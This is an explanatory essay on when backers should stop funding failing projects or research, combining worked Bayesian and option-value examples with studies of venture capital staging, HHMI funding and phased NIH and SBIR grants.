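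*Inheriting Losers* (Jin and Scherbina, 2011) found that new managers who took over a mutual fund sold the shares that had recently done worst at a higher rate than the fund's other shares, even after adjusting for how continuing managers at other funds traded the same shares. The previous managers could not have hidden the losses by refusing to sell, because share prices are public and a fund's reported value already includes such losses. They could still have avoided admitting that they no longer expected a recovery. Their reluctance fits self-justification or a dislike of accepting losses at least as well as it fits a concern for reputation.

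None of these studies can fully separate those motives, since a successor is free of all of them at once. The motive may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether changing the decision-maker leads to more terminations. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) tested such advice in a working organisation and gave conditional support to separating the first decision from later ones. The motive does matter for other remedies. Giving observers better information should help if backers are protecting their reputation, but may do little if they have persuaded themselves that the bet has not failed.

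### When loyalty is worth paying for

Continuing to fund a failing bet can also protect the organisation's reputation, which may benefit both the backer and its investors. Fred Wilson, the venture investor who writes AVC, has warned about sunk costs, but he reported that his firm had put more money into every company in which it had made a seed investment, a small first investment in a new company. He thought most of these follow-on investments were good, but a few were marginal or plainly bad. The firm made those largely to protect its reputation, because an investor who continues to support only one seed company in ten may not see many good ones in future.

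The continuation rule counts this benefit in favor of continuing, because it lies in the future and depends on the decision. Suppose a fund makes ten seed investments and would drop three of them if it considered only the return on the new money. It instead gives each of the three another 200,000 and gets back 120,000 on average, so its loyalty costs 240,000. If founders hear of this and bring the fund one extra investment worth 300,000 more than it costs, the policy gains more than it loses. If the fund gave each company 1 million at the same rate of return, it would lose 1.2 million and the policy would be a mistake. Wilson's firm estimated what the reputation was worth and kept such investments small.

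Without that discipline, the firm's policy could easily become an excuse. Any investor can describe a bad follow-on investment as loyalty, and Guler found that venture capitalists do feel pressure to stand by their companies. An investor who set a limit on the cost beforehand is more believable than one who first mentions loyalty when a favourite company runs out of money.

However, one of Wilson's readers pointed out that a founder will notice if the firm makes a smaller payment than usual, and may conclude that it has lost faith. Another asked why investors in the current fund should care about the firm's reputation if they do not plan to invest with it again. These investors pay for the bad follow-on investment, but the better opportunities may not arrive until the next fund.

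## When is it right to keep funding research that has shown no success?

The backers in the last section mostly knew that their projects were bad and had reasons to hide it. In research, a backer may examine a project honestly after five years without results and still not know whether it is bad. Defenders of such projects often say, usually correctly, that great successes are rare and pay for all the other projects, but whether that justifies another year of funding depends on what other projects the backer could start instead.

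### A few projects supply most of the returns

Economists call payoffs heavy-tailed when a few projects supply most of the total. The best figures come from venture capital, because most companies that succeed are eventually priced. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) cite Sahlman's finding that 10% of investments produce 85% of returns, and Hall and Woodward's finding that about half of the venture-backed companies in their sample returned nothing. That half includes companies that have merely gone quiet. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's own sample of 12,285 American start-ups, 27% went bankrupt. The share rises to 55% only if it includes companies still private more than five years after their last funding round.

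The Pareto distribution is a common model of such returns, in which the most successful share *q* of projects holds a share of the total equal to *q* raised to the power (1 − 1/*a*). The closer *a* is to 1, the more the top projects hold. Sahlman's figure means that 0.1 raised to this power is 0.85, so *a* is about 1.08. The top 1% of investments would then hold 72% of all returns. This is only an approximation, because a Pareto distribution excludes investments that return nothing. If it describes only the half that return something, *a* is about 1.11 and the top 1% of all investments hold roughly two thirds of the returns.

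With payoffs like these, an observer can learn little from a backer's record. A backer who picks 20 projects at random has an 82% chance of missing the top 1% altogether. Suppose one backer's projects each have a 1% chance of a huge success and another's each have a 2% chance. If we see 20 failures in a row from one of them, without knowing which, the probability that this is the weaker backer rises only from 50% to 55%.

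A high failure rate does not prove bad judgement. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded when the venture market was busy were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were valued more highly and had more patents. Investors seem to have taken bigger risks in those years, not simply made worse choices. Until some investments succeed, risky choices and bad ones look the same, so a research funder with no results can always claim it was being bold.

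A lack of success is stronger evidence about a single project than about the person who chose it, and a backer can work out how strong that evidence is.

### How long to wait

Suppose a project costs 1 million a year and has a 10% chance of being good. A good project has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, and success pays 100 million and ends the project. A bad project never succeeds. This is a simple version of what *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) calls the canonical model of experimentation.

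Out of 1,000 such projects, 100 are good. In the first year 20 of these succeed, which leaves 980 projects without a success, 80 of them good. A backer whose project has failed for one year should therefore put the chance that it is good at 80 in 980, or 8.2%. After two years, the chance is 64 in 964, or 6.6%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. After *n* years, 100 × 0.8^*n* good projects and all 900 bad ones are still without a success.

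| Fruitless years so far | Chance that the project is good | Expected payoff from one more year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.2% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 0.87 |

If the backer has no other use for the money, another year is worth funding as long as its expected payoff exceeds its cost of 1 million. The backer should therefore stop after four years without success. It needs to look only one year ahead because the project's prospects can only get worse while it keeps failing, so if next year is not worth funding, no later year will be either.

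If success instead pays 1 billion, the backer can continue until the chance that the project is good falls below 0.5%. That chance is 0.61% after 13 fruitless years and 0.49% after 14, so the backer should stop after 14. Each fruitless year cuts the odds by a fifth, so ten of them cut the odds about tenfold. A payoff ten times as large therefore justifies ten more years of funding, which is the usual argument for persistence in research and is correct in this case.

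### When the backer could start something else

Continuing to fund a project that has shown no success stops being right once the backer can switch, at no extra cost, to a new project that is as promising as the old one was at the start. After one fruitless year, the old project has an 8.2% chance of being good, while the new one has a 10% chance. Both would cost 1 million next year and pay the same if they succeeded, so the backer should switch. This holds whether success pays 100 million or 1 billion, because the larger payoff raises the value of both projects in the same proportion.

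Starting a project usually costs money, because the backer has to find the researchers, review the proposal and equip a laboratory. Suppose the backer needs only one success, can always find another project as promising as the first, and pays 1 million to start each one. It should choose the waiting time with the lowest expected spending per success. If it drops every project after one fruitless year, it spends 2 million on each for a 2% chance of success, or 100 million per success. If it waits up to two years, it spends 2.98 million on average, because some projects succeed in the first year, and has a 3.6% chance, which works out to 83 million per success. Waiting up to three years is best, at 81 million per success, since waiting up to four raises the figure to 83 million again.

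| Cost of starting a new project | Fruitless years to allow if success pays 100 million | If success pays 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| 2 million | 4 | 4 |
| 5 million | 4 | 6 |
| 20 million | 4 | 9 |
| No new project available | 4 | 14 |

With a payoff of 100 million, a new project is worth only about 2 million before the cost of starting it. If starting costs more than that, the backer stops after four years and funds nothing further. With a payoff of 1 billion, new projects remain worth starting at much higher costs, and the backer keeps funding an unsuccessful project for longer as the start-up cost rises. A start-up cost above about a quarter of a million is enough to justify a second year of funding.

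A larger payoff can be a reason to give up sooner. Suppose a backer wants as many successes as it can get but can run only one project at a time, and each project costs 1 million to start. To earn the most per year, it should drop a project after three years without success if a success pays 100 million, but after only one year if it pays 1 billion. Each year spent on a project with fading prospects delays the next good chance, and that delay loses more money when the payoff is larger.

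A large potential payoff justifies long persistence only when good alternatives are scarce or costly to start. People who defend a struggling project by pointing to what it could achieve also need to show that the backer could not pursue something just as valuable by starting afresh.

The example assumes that a good project could succeed in any year, including the first. Many can't, because somebody first has to build an instrument or breed a strain of mice. If even a good project could not succeed until its fourth year, the backer would learn nothing about a project's quality from three years without success, and should not count them against it. Those years would have the same effect as a start-up cost of 3 million, since any replacement would have to go through them too. With a payoff of 1 billion, the backer should then allow five more years without success, or eight in all.

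Unclear signals can also be a reason to keep funding. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* presents a model in which, under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes committing to one line of investment better than staying flexible.

### Choosing which project to fund next

The statistician John Gittins found a general rule for choosing, period by period, among several independent projects whose prospects are uncertain. The backer gives each project a score, now called the Gittins index, and in each period funds the project with the highest score. The score is the guaranteed return per period that the backer would value as much as the project, assuming the backer can leave the project at any time. The rule is convenient because the backer can calculate each project's score without looking at the others.

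In the learning example, a project's score equals its expected payoff from the next year, because its prospects only decline while it fails. The score falls from 2.00 to 1.63 after the first fruitless year. Multiplying every payoff by ten would multiply every score by ten and leave the ranking unchanged.

Under the rule, a backer can also return to a project after switching away from it. A backer with two such projects, and a payoff of 100 million, should fund one for a year, then the other for a year, then go back to the first. It should abandon both only after each has had four fruitless years. But this assumes that a project can be paused and resumed with nothing lost. If the researchers would find other jobs in the meantime, pausing a project is close to ending it.

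*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a related problem, which *Gittins Index, Pandora’s Box, and Miller’s Model of Learning and Labor Market* (Heckman, 2021) treats as an application of the same ideas. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize, pays a fee to open each one, and can keep only the best prize. Each box has a reservation price, which is the value of a prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and stopping (*Optimal Search and One-Sided Search*, 2015). If delay does not reduce the value of a prize, the expected gain above the reservation price equals the fee. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

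*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) recounts an example of Weitzman's in which one box has the higher expected value, the lower cost and the lower variance, yet the searcher should open the other box first. Suppose that testing project A costs 1 million and reveals a value of 8 or 12 million with equal probability. Testing project B costs 2 million and reveals a value of 40 million with a 20% chance, and otherwise nothing. A is worth more on average, but the backer should test B first because its reservation price is 30 million and A's is only 10 million. If B succeeds, the backer can skip testing A, whereas B would be worth testing whatever A revealed. Testing B first is worth 13.2 million on average, compared with 13.0 million for testing A first.

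Weitzman's rule therefore gives backers a good reason to try long shots early, but no reason to stay with one that has failed its test. People who cite heavy-tailed payoffs to defend an old project are often using an argument for starting new ones.

### Tolerating failure in people

Many researchers and funders say science needs more tolerance for failure. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out when this is true. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and can use either a conventional method or a new one with an unknown chance of success.

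Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 40% chance of always working and otherwise never works. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice can expect one success. If she tries the new method first, she can expect 0.4 successes in the first period. In the second period, she uses it again if it worked and returns to the conventional method if it failed, which add 0.4 and 0.3 successes on average. The total is 1.1, so she should try the new method even though it is more likely than the conventional one to fail at first.

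But if she would be fired for an early failure, she will prefer the conventional method, which gives her a 50% chance of keeping her job after the first period instead of 40%. Manso shows that an employer who wants exploration should pay nothing for early success, since the conventional method produces it more often, and should reward later success. When a new approach is especially likely to fail at first, the employer may even do best to pay for an early failure, because it is evidence that the researcher tried something new.

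The researcher in this plan drops the new method as soon as it fails. Manso argues for tolerating failure in people, which does not justify continuing a failed project. A backer following his advice would keep a researcher on after a failed experiment and encourage her to try something else, rather than keep paying for the same experiment.

In Manso's model, an employer may sometimes have to promise a researcher more patience than it would later choose. Once she has failed, dismissing her might save money, and the continuation rule would then favor dismissal, even though she was willing to explore because the employer had promised to keep her. However, the threat of dismissal also discourages idleness, so Manso finds that the employer can do best by committing to dismiss researchers either more or less readily than it would later choose. Halac et al. show that an employer who cannot observe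 a researcher's ability or effort typically earns most by getting less able researchers to stop before they should.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) is the best-known test of these ideas. It compares two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organisation, appoints scientists for about five years at a time, leaves them free to change direction and gives those it drops two more years of funding. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers are less forgiving at renewal.

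Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied largely on NIH grants. They excluded people with no close counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

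The study's preferred estimates imply that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that attracted less attention, adjusted for age of the paper, than anything they had written before their appointment. Their work used newer scientific terms and changed topic more. These findings are consistent with the scientists taking more risks, and are harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well.

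The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five. A funder that scheduled its review for year three would therefore have found no benefit.

HHMI tolerated failure only for a limited time. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of those remaining at the second. A scientist's recent achievements made no clear difference to the outcome of the first review but strongly affected that of the second. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", and HHMI seems to have given researchers that assurance through its first review.

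The study has two main weaknesses. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have been good at spotting people ready to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they did not produce more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. The study is therefore stronger evidence that secure funding leads good scientists to explore than that it is a better use of a fixed budget. It also concerns an elite group, and ordinary applicants might produce less with the same freedom.

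### Research that nobody can prove has failed

HHMI's scientists could drop an idea and keep their funding. This is efficient if they drop bad ideas, but a backer may never see a project end. Adner and Levinthal (2004) explain in *What Is Not a Real Option* why this freedom to change ideas makes open-ended research hard to stop.

A popular argument for funding uncertain projects treats them as real options, which are investments that give a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. A small first payment can be worthwhile even if the project will probably fail, because the company can stop when the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal reply that this value exists only if the company does stop. In the learning example, a project with a payoff of 100 million is worth starting if the backer will leave after four fruitless years, because the backer gains 2.0 million on average.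 If the backer will hold on for 14 years, it loses 3.5 million on average and should not start the project.

Adner and Levinthal think companies will often keep funding research that has not succeeded, because nobody can prove that a project has failed. Although one success shows that a technology can work, a missed target shows only that this team did not reach it with this budget by this date. Supporters can always ask for more time, suggest another technical approach or find a different use for the product. Managers at one innovative company told them of a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that kept being extended. The people running a project also know less than the executives above them about what else the company could spend the money on.

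Bayes' rule partly answers this objection. A backer does not need proof of failure to stop, and in the example it stops while a 4.4% chance of success remains. But the calculation needs a fixed definition of success. If researchers change the goal in year four, they can argue, sometimes correctly, that the four fruitless years were evidence against a different project and that the new one should start at the original 10%. A backer can treat the new direction as a new proposal and ask whether it would fund strangers with the same skills and equipment to pursue it. That comparison still credits the team for anything useful it has built.

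Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix a project's targets, deadlines and intended market in advance. They admit that a team held to its original aim may have to ignore a valuable discovery made along the way. Some critics treated this as a practical difficulty that better management could solve. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answered that the trade-off comes with any experimentation that turns up new possibilities. A backer who wants to keep such discoveries must accept that some wasteful projects will continue.

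HHMI's approach reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Scientists can change their goals at any time, but outsiders judge their work as a whole on a date the scientists can't change. This approach requires work that outsiders can judge. HHMI asked its scientists to submit their five best papers, and reviewers could tell whether other biologists had found those papers useful.

### Stories of persistence

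People who argue for patience often point to neglected research that eventually succeeded. A common example is messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn it into a treatment. Funders repeatedly rejected her applications, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005, she and Drew Weissman reported that a chemical change made the molecule far less likely to provoke inflammation. Two of the main Covid-19 vaccines used this change, and the pair won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

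Karikó's story shows that a line of research can look hopeless for more than a decade and still be enormously valuable, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, since we hear about her only because she succeeded. Azoulay and colleagues describe the similar case of Mario Capecchi, whom NIH reviewers advised in 1980 to drop his work on altering genes in mice. He put most of his grant into it anyway and later won a Nobel Prize. Capecchi said that if he had not obtained good data in time, his funding would have ended and "we would not be talking about gene targeting today".

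Selecting stories in this way hides the cost of persistence. Suppose that every backer of the 1,000 projects in the learning example, where each success pays 100 million, ignores the four-year limit and holds on for 14 years. After four years, 941 projects have not succeeded. About 37 of them succeed over the next ten years, and each of those teams can truthfully say that a sensible backer would have given up on them. Together they bring in 3.7 billion, but continuing all 941 projects has cost 9.2 billion.

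If each success had paid 1 billion instead, the same 37 projects would have brought in 37 billion, and without good alternatives, persisting would have been right. The stories would be the same in both cases, so to learn from them, one would also have to find and follow the other projects that looked equally weak at the time.

Lists of missed opportunities are misleading for the same reason. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe how the venture capital firm Bessemer turned down Google, Apple, Intel and FedEx. Sequoia invested 12.5 million dollars in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth 4 billion when it sold in 2005. Bessemer publishes a list of its famous refusals, but it must also have refused many companies that went on to fail, and no one could judge its decisions without counting those too.

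## Does releasing money in stages make stopping routine?

A backer who decides at the outset to stop a project after four years without results may still find a reason to pay for a fifth. If the project already has its whole budget, stopping it requires someone to propose taking money away from colleagues who are still working. Staged financing releases the money in parts, so the work ends when one part runs out unless someone approves the next.

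Even without staging, venture capitalists' control rights can let them close a company and take back its unspent money, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) point out in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*. With staging, they rarely need to, because funding stops by default unless they approve the next stage. But that default doesn't guarantee better decisions. Feldman and Wong found that people were slightly more willing to continue when continuing required an action, and projects passed Sony Ericsson's gates on outdated forecasts.

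### What a test is worth

Suppose a project costs 10 million and has a 10% chance of paying 60 million. The expected payoff is 6 million, so a backer that funds it outright loses 4 million on average. Now suppose the backer can spend 1 million on a test before committing the other 9 million.

Of 100 such projects, 10 are good and 90 are bad. Testing them all costs 100 million. If the test is perfect, the backer finishes only the 10 good projects, which costs another 90 million and brings in 600 million. The backer gains 410 million, or 4.1 million per project.

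Real tests are imperfect. If this one passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, 8 good and 18 bad projects pass. Finishing these 26 costs 234 million, and the 8 good ones return 480 million. After the cost of testing, the backer gains 146 million, or 1.46 million per project.

The other 74 projects fail the test, and only 2 of them are good. If the reviewers still continue half of them, those 37 projects cost another 333 million to finish and include, on average, one good project worth 60 million. This turns the gain of 1.46 million per project into a loss of 1.27 million.

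| 100 projects, in millions | Testing | Finishing | Payoffs | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything outright | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | −4.00 |
| Perfect test | 100 | 90 | 600 | +4.10 |
| Imperfect test, stop every project that fails it | 100 | 234 | 480 | +1.46 |
| Imperfect test, continue half of those that fail it | 100 | 567 | 540 | −1.27 |

The gain disappears once reviewers continue about 27% of the projects that fail. A backer that expects to continue more than that should not start such projects. Adner and Levinthal make this point about real options. The backer may not notice the problem, because people will remember the one project in 37 that failed its test and then succeeded.

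The more an experiment's result could change a backer's decision, the more the backer should be willing to pay for it. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average. An experiment has a 10% chance of producing good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, while bad news would lower it to zero. After good news, an investor would pay $11 million for something worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. Since good news has a 10% chance, the experiment is worth running at any price up to $8.9 million, even though the project would still need the full $11 million afterwards.

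Venture capitalists need tests like this because their first impressions don't predict success well. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite a study of one successful firm, in which partners' scores for companies at the time of first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the companies turned out. The partners may have been better at spotting hopeless applicants, since these scores cover only companies the firm funded.

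### When investors use shorter stages

Investors check on companies more often when there is more reason to worry about what a founder will do with the money. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found more frequent monitoring in industries that spent heavily on research, had few tangible assets such as buildings and machines, or had market values well above the accounting value of their assets. An investor can sell a failed company's machines but may recover nothing from its unfinished research, so it makes sense to risk less at a time in research-heavy companies.

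Companies on the stock market show a similar pattern. *Public market staging* (2012) found that research-intensive companies raised less in their initial share offering, relative to the outside money they needed, and returned to investors for more money sooner. This makes it less likely that the pattern Gompers found is only a custom of venture capital firms.

In *Venture Capital and Sequential Investments*, Bergemann, Hege and Peng modelled the pace of investment in ventures. Each venture in their model has an unknown point beyond which it cannot progress, and it fails if it reaches that point before it is complete. The model predicts that investors will spread their money over more rounds when the risk of failure is larger. They also found that, in US investments from 1987 to 2002, information arriving during development mattered more to investment decisions than information available before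 launch.

So investors use stages where they have the most to learn, and they respond to what they learn. But they may still not stop often enough. The investors Guler studied also paid in rounds, yet they became less likely to withdraw as expected returns fell.

### When the threat to stop is empty

Staging can fail even if the backer makes no mistake at any review. Economists call this problem the soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai first used for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which expected the government to cover their losses. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite a 1995 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin for its account of how the problem affects which projects get funded.

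Suppose a backer spends 5 million to start a project. A good project then returns 8 million. A bad one has returned nothing by this point, but would return 6 million if the backer spent another 5 million. The bad project would cost 10 million in total, so the backer would never knowingly have started it. But once the first 5 million is gone, finishing the project costs 5 million and returns 6 million, so a backer who weighs only future costs and returns will continue.

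Founders can predict that the backer will make a second payment to rescue a bad project, so those with bad projects will apply if they benefit from running a funded one. A promise never to make second payments would keep them away if they believed it, but they would not, because the backer will later have good reason to break it. Each second payment is correct when the backer makes it, so this is not escalation. The backer loses money because it cannot commit itself in advance to refusing.

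Dewatripont and Maskin argued that dividing finance among many small lenders can make the threat to stop funding believable. A small lender cannot afford the second payment alone and must bring in another lender. Since it will have to share the proceeds, it has less reason to work at making the rescue succeed, so the rescue may no longer be worth paying for. But good projects that are slow may also lose their funding.

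Venture capitalists face a version of this problem when a company's assets would be worth little to anyone else. *Preferred Stock in Venture Capital Financing* (Ippolito, 2007) models investors who would like to punish poor performance by closing the company, but who renegotiate instead because closing it would lose them money. Preferred stock reduces the problem by paying investors first from whatever a closure recovers. This increases their share of *S* in the continuation rule, which makes stopping more attractive to them.

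A backer can check for a soft budget constraint before making the first payment by asking whether it would pay for the second stage even if the first went badly. If it would, the project's cost is the 10 million for both stages rather than the 5 million for the first.

### Polished results

A review also gives founders a reason to make their results look better than they are. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, Cornelli and Yosha call this window dressing, where a founder improves a project's short-term performance so that the investor is less likely to close it.

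In the 100-project example, suppose founders learn to present their results so well that half of the bad projects pass the test, instead of 20%. The backer then finishes 45 bad projects along with the 8 good ones, and its average gain of 1.46 million becomes an average loss of 0.97 million. The backer loses money on average whenever more than about 38% of bad projects pass, even if its reviewers stop every project that fails.

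Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. A founder who exaggerates makes the investor less likely to close the company but more likely to convert the loan and take a share of it. The second effect discourages exaggeration. A foundation that makes grants has no loan to convert, so it would need some other way to discourage grantees from polishing their results.

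Founders may also spend the money on something other than the project. In *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, Bergemann and Hege model a founder who controls how the funds are used while both sides learn whether the project is good. The investor has to give the founder enough of the proceeds to make honest work worthwhile. This can become so expensive that the project ends while it is still worth continuing. Monitoring and occasionally replacing managers reduce the waste.

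### Sound projects that run out of money

A project can pass its test and still end because nobody funds the next stage. Investors call this financing risk. In the worked example, if three in ten of the projects that pass cannot raise the remaining 9 million, the average gain falls from 1.46 million to 0.72 million. The risk grows with the number of stages. A sound company with an 80% chance of raising each round of money has a 64% chance of getting through two rounds and a 33% chance of getting through five.

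Investors can protect a company by giving it more at the start. In 2008, Sequoia advised its companies to raise as much as possible. But as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue, larger early payments reduce option value, because the investor has less money left to withhold if the news is bad. This trade-off is worst for the most innovative companies, since stopping early is worth most when a project is very uncertain. An active acquisitions market helps, because a promising company that cannot raise money can sell itself to a larger one.

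Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimated how often start-ups run out of funding too soon. In his model, investors pay in stages because founders may hide failure, and companies have to search for each new round of funding. He fitted the model to the funding histories of US start-ups first funded between 2005 and 2015. In the model, about 40% of start-ups close although continuing would have been worthwhile, and half of these would have been acquired or listed on a stock market if their funding had continued.

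The same model implies that many start-ups continue when they should have closed. Investors who worry about the next round fund companies for longer, which also gives founders more time to hide bad news. Parry estimates that at any time, 12% of start-ups with money left from their last round should already have closed, while 23% of viable ones are looking for funding.

The 40% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Parry's main estimates treat all start-ups as alike when they begin. If investors could in fact see that some were weaker, the model may count sensible refusals as bad luck. It also counts a closure as premature if a founder with plenty of cash would have continued, even though a fund with limited money may have had a better use for it.

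Still, the model suggests that a backer should think about later stages before funding more first stages. When Parry applied it to the United Kingdom, moving 5% of venture funding from early rounds to late ones led to fewer companies being started but 15% more stock-market listings.

### Cheaper tests and the projects they favour

Before 2006, an internet company had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. That year Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts, which made the first stage cheaper to fund. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines how investors responded. It compares industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with those that did not, such as drugs and semiconductors. The data cover the first funding rounds of 8,961 companies between 2002 and 2010.

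In the industries that benefited from cloud computing, first funding rounds shrank by 15% to 27% relative to other industries. The total raised by companies that survived for at least three years did not change. Cloud computing had therefore made it cheaper to find out whether a company would work, but not to build a successful one.

Venture capitalists responded with an approach known in the industry as "spray and pray". They funded many more companies, abandoned more of them, and were less likely to take a seat on a company's board. The number of first investments they made each year in these industries nearly doubled, with no matching rise in follow-on investments.

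This is the closest thing to direct evidence that stopping can become routine. But venture capitalists had staged their investments long before 2006, so staging alone did not make stopping routine. The first payment had become small enough for an investor to treat it as money spent on information. An investor with a small stake, no board seat and many other companies probably also found it easier to walk away.

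More failures could mean that investors were funding worse companies. Ewens and colleagues considered this by working out which companies become worth funding when the first round gets cheaper. Suppose a company will be worth 30 million before its second round if the first goes well, and nothing otherwise. The investor needs at least a 13% chance that the first round will go well if it costs 4 million, but only a 7% chance if it costs 2 million. A cheaper first round therefore makes it worth funding companies that are less likely to succeed, as well as companies that would be worth less if they did.

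Long shots should rise more in value after passing their first stage than companies with an ordinary chance of passing but a smaller eventual payoff. A company that had a 20% chance of passing becomes five times as valuable when it passes, and one that had a 10% chance becomes ten times as valuable. Ewens and colleagues found that companies in the affected industries failed more often, but those that raised a second round rose in value by nearly 20% more than comparable companies elsewhere. This suggests that investors had mostly added long shots. It does not show that they dropped the right companies, because a good company abandoned after one small payment would also count as a failure.

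Cheap tests also changed which industries got the money. The number of companies receiving first funding rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the industries that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 in the others, whose share of the total fell from about 48% to 39%. Ewens and colleagues conclude that venture capital shifted away from complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. Parry's model gives a similar result. In it, software and services make up 61% of venture-backed start-ups, but would make up 53% if founders and investors could find and trust each other without difficulty.

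This shift does not depend on which ideas would do the most good. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite clean energy and cancer treatment as fields where learning is so slow and expensive that investors run few experiments, despite intense public interest. They suggest that universities and governments should take on such work when its benefits to society are large. Those funders may then be left with the projects least suited to staging.

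Cheaper tests can sometimes bring back private investors. A test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, but advances in supercomputing have made it much cheaper to simulate a new design before building one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that Bill Gates, who backed the nuclear company TerraPower, gave this as a reason for the revival of nuclear start-ups. In their earlier example, cutting the cost of the experiment from $8.9 million to $5.5 million would make the project worth starting even if its second stage cost as much as $45 million, up from a limit of $11 million.

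### Who accepts money from a backer that stops readily?

A founder who leaves a secure job for a project wants assurance that it will last. Suppose the founder of the 10-million project would lose the equivalent of 2 million in income and reputation if the backer closed it after the test. With the imperfect test, the backer closes the project 74% of the time, so the founder's average loss is 1.48 million. The project gains only 1.46 million on average, so no division of the proceeds would make both sides willing to start.

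If the backer promised to finish whatever it starts, it would expect to lose 4 million on average on this project, so it would refuse to fund it. But it could make the same promise to a founder whose project costs 10 million and has an 80% chance of paying 15 million, because that project is worth funding without a test. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) make this argument in general form in *Innovation Policies*. Patience encourages people to try new things, but a backer committed to patience will choose less radical projects because it has given up the option to stop. If every backer competes for founders by promising patience, the most radical projects may get no funding.

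The conflict would be milder if backers could decide how patient to be with each project separately. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think they often can't, because a reputation, a company culture or an employment law applies to every project. The venture capital firm Founders Fund advertised that it had never removed a founder. A reputation for patience may also sustain itself, because when few projects close early, an early closure looks worse for the founder, and founders then want patience even more.

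Evidence for this trade-off is still thin. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite two early studies that support it, and note that companies' own venture capital arms, which are thought to tolerate failure more, earn lower returns than ordinary venture capital firms. Giving up the option to stop could explain the lower returns, but so could the fact that these companies also invest for reasons other than profit, such as access to new technology.

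The Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoided part of the conflict by committing to scientists instead of projects. A venture capitalist can rarely do the same, because closing the project usually means closing the company that employs the founder.

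## What happens when science funders pay in phases?

Public agencies and foundations also fund research in stages. A phased grant usually begins with a small award to test an idea, followed by a larger one if the test goes well. The funder owns no shares in the result, so it doesn't profit from choosing the right project. It also has less reason than an investor to find out what happened to the projects it dropped.

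### Who decides on the second award

Some funders judge each project against its own milestones, while others make it compete again. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses milestones in two kinds of two-phase award, R21/R33 and UG3/UH3. NIH staff take a more active part in the research under UG3/UH3 awards. Amounts and durations vary with the call for proposals, but the first phase often lasts up to two years and the second up to three.

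Under an archived procedure from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, programme staff decide whether the scientists have met their milestones, sometimes with help from outside consultants. If they have, the staff consider the project's priority and the institute's budget. The second award begins only if the staff approve it. Otherwise, NIAID closes the grant when the first phase ends. NIDA, the drug abuse institute, sets similar conditions in its *Application Instructions for Phase II Type 4 Transition Applications*. Programme staff also make the judgement at NINDS, the neurology institute, according to its *Phased and Transition Awards*.

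A project can meet every milestone and still lose its funding. Ending the funding may be the right decision if the money would do more good elsewhere. But staff who have worked with a project for two years may have become attached to it, and the procedure doesn't require them to consult an outsider.

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which 11 US agencies fund research at small companies, normally asks for a new proposal before Phase II. At the Department of Energy in 2013, Phase I paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work, and winners could then apply for up to $1 million over two years in Phase II. The two designs overlap because NIDA's milestone instructions also cover some small-business awards.

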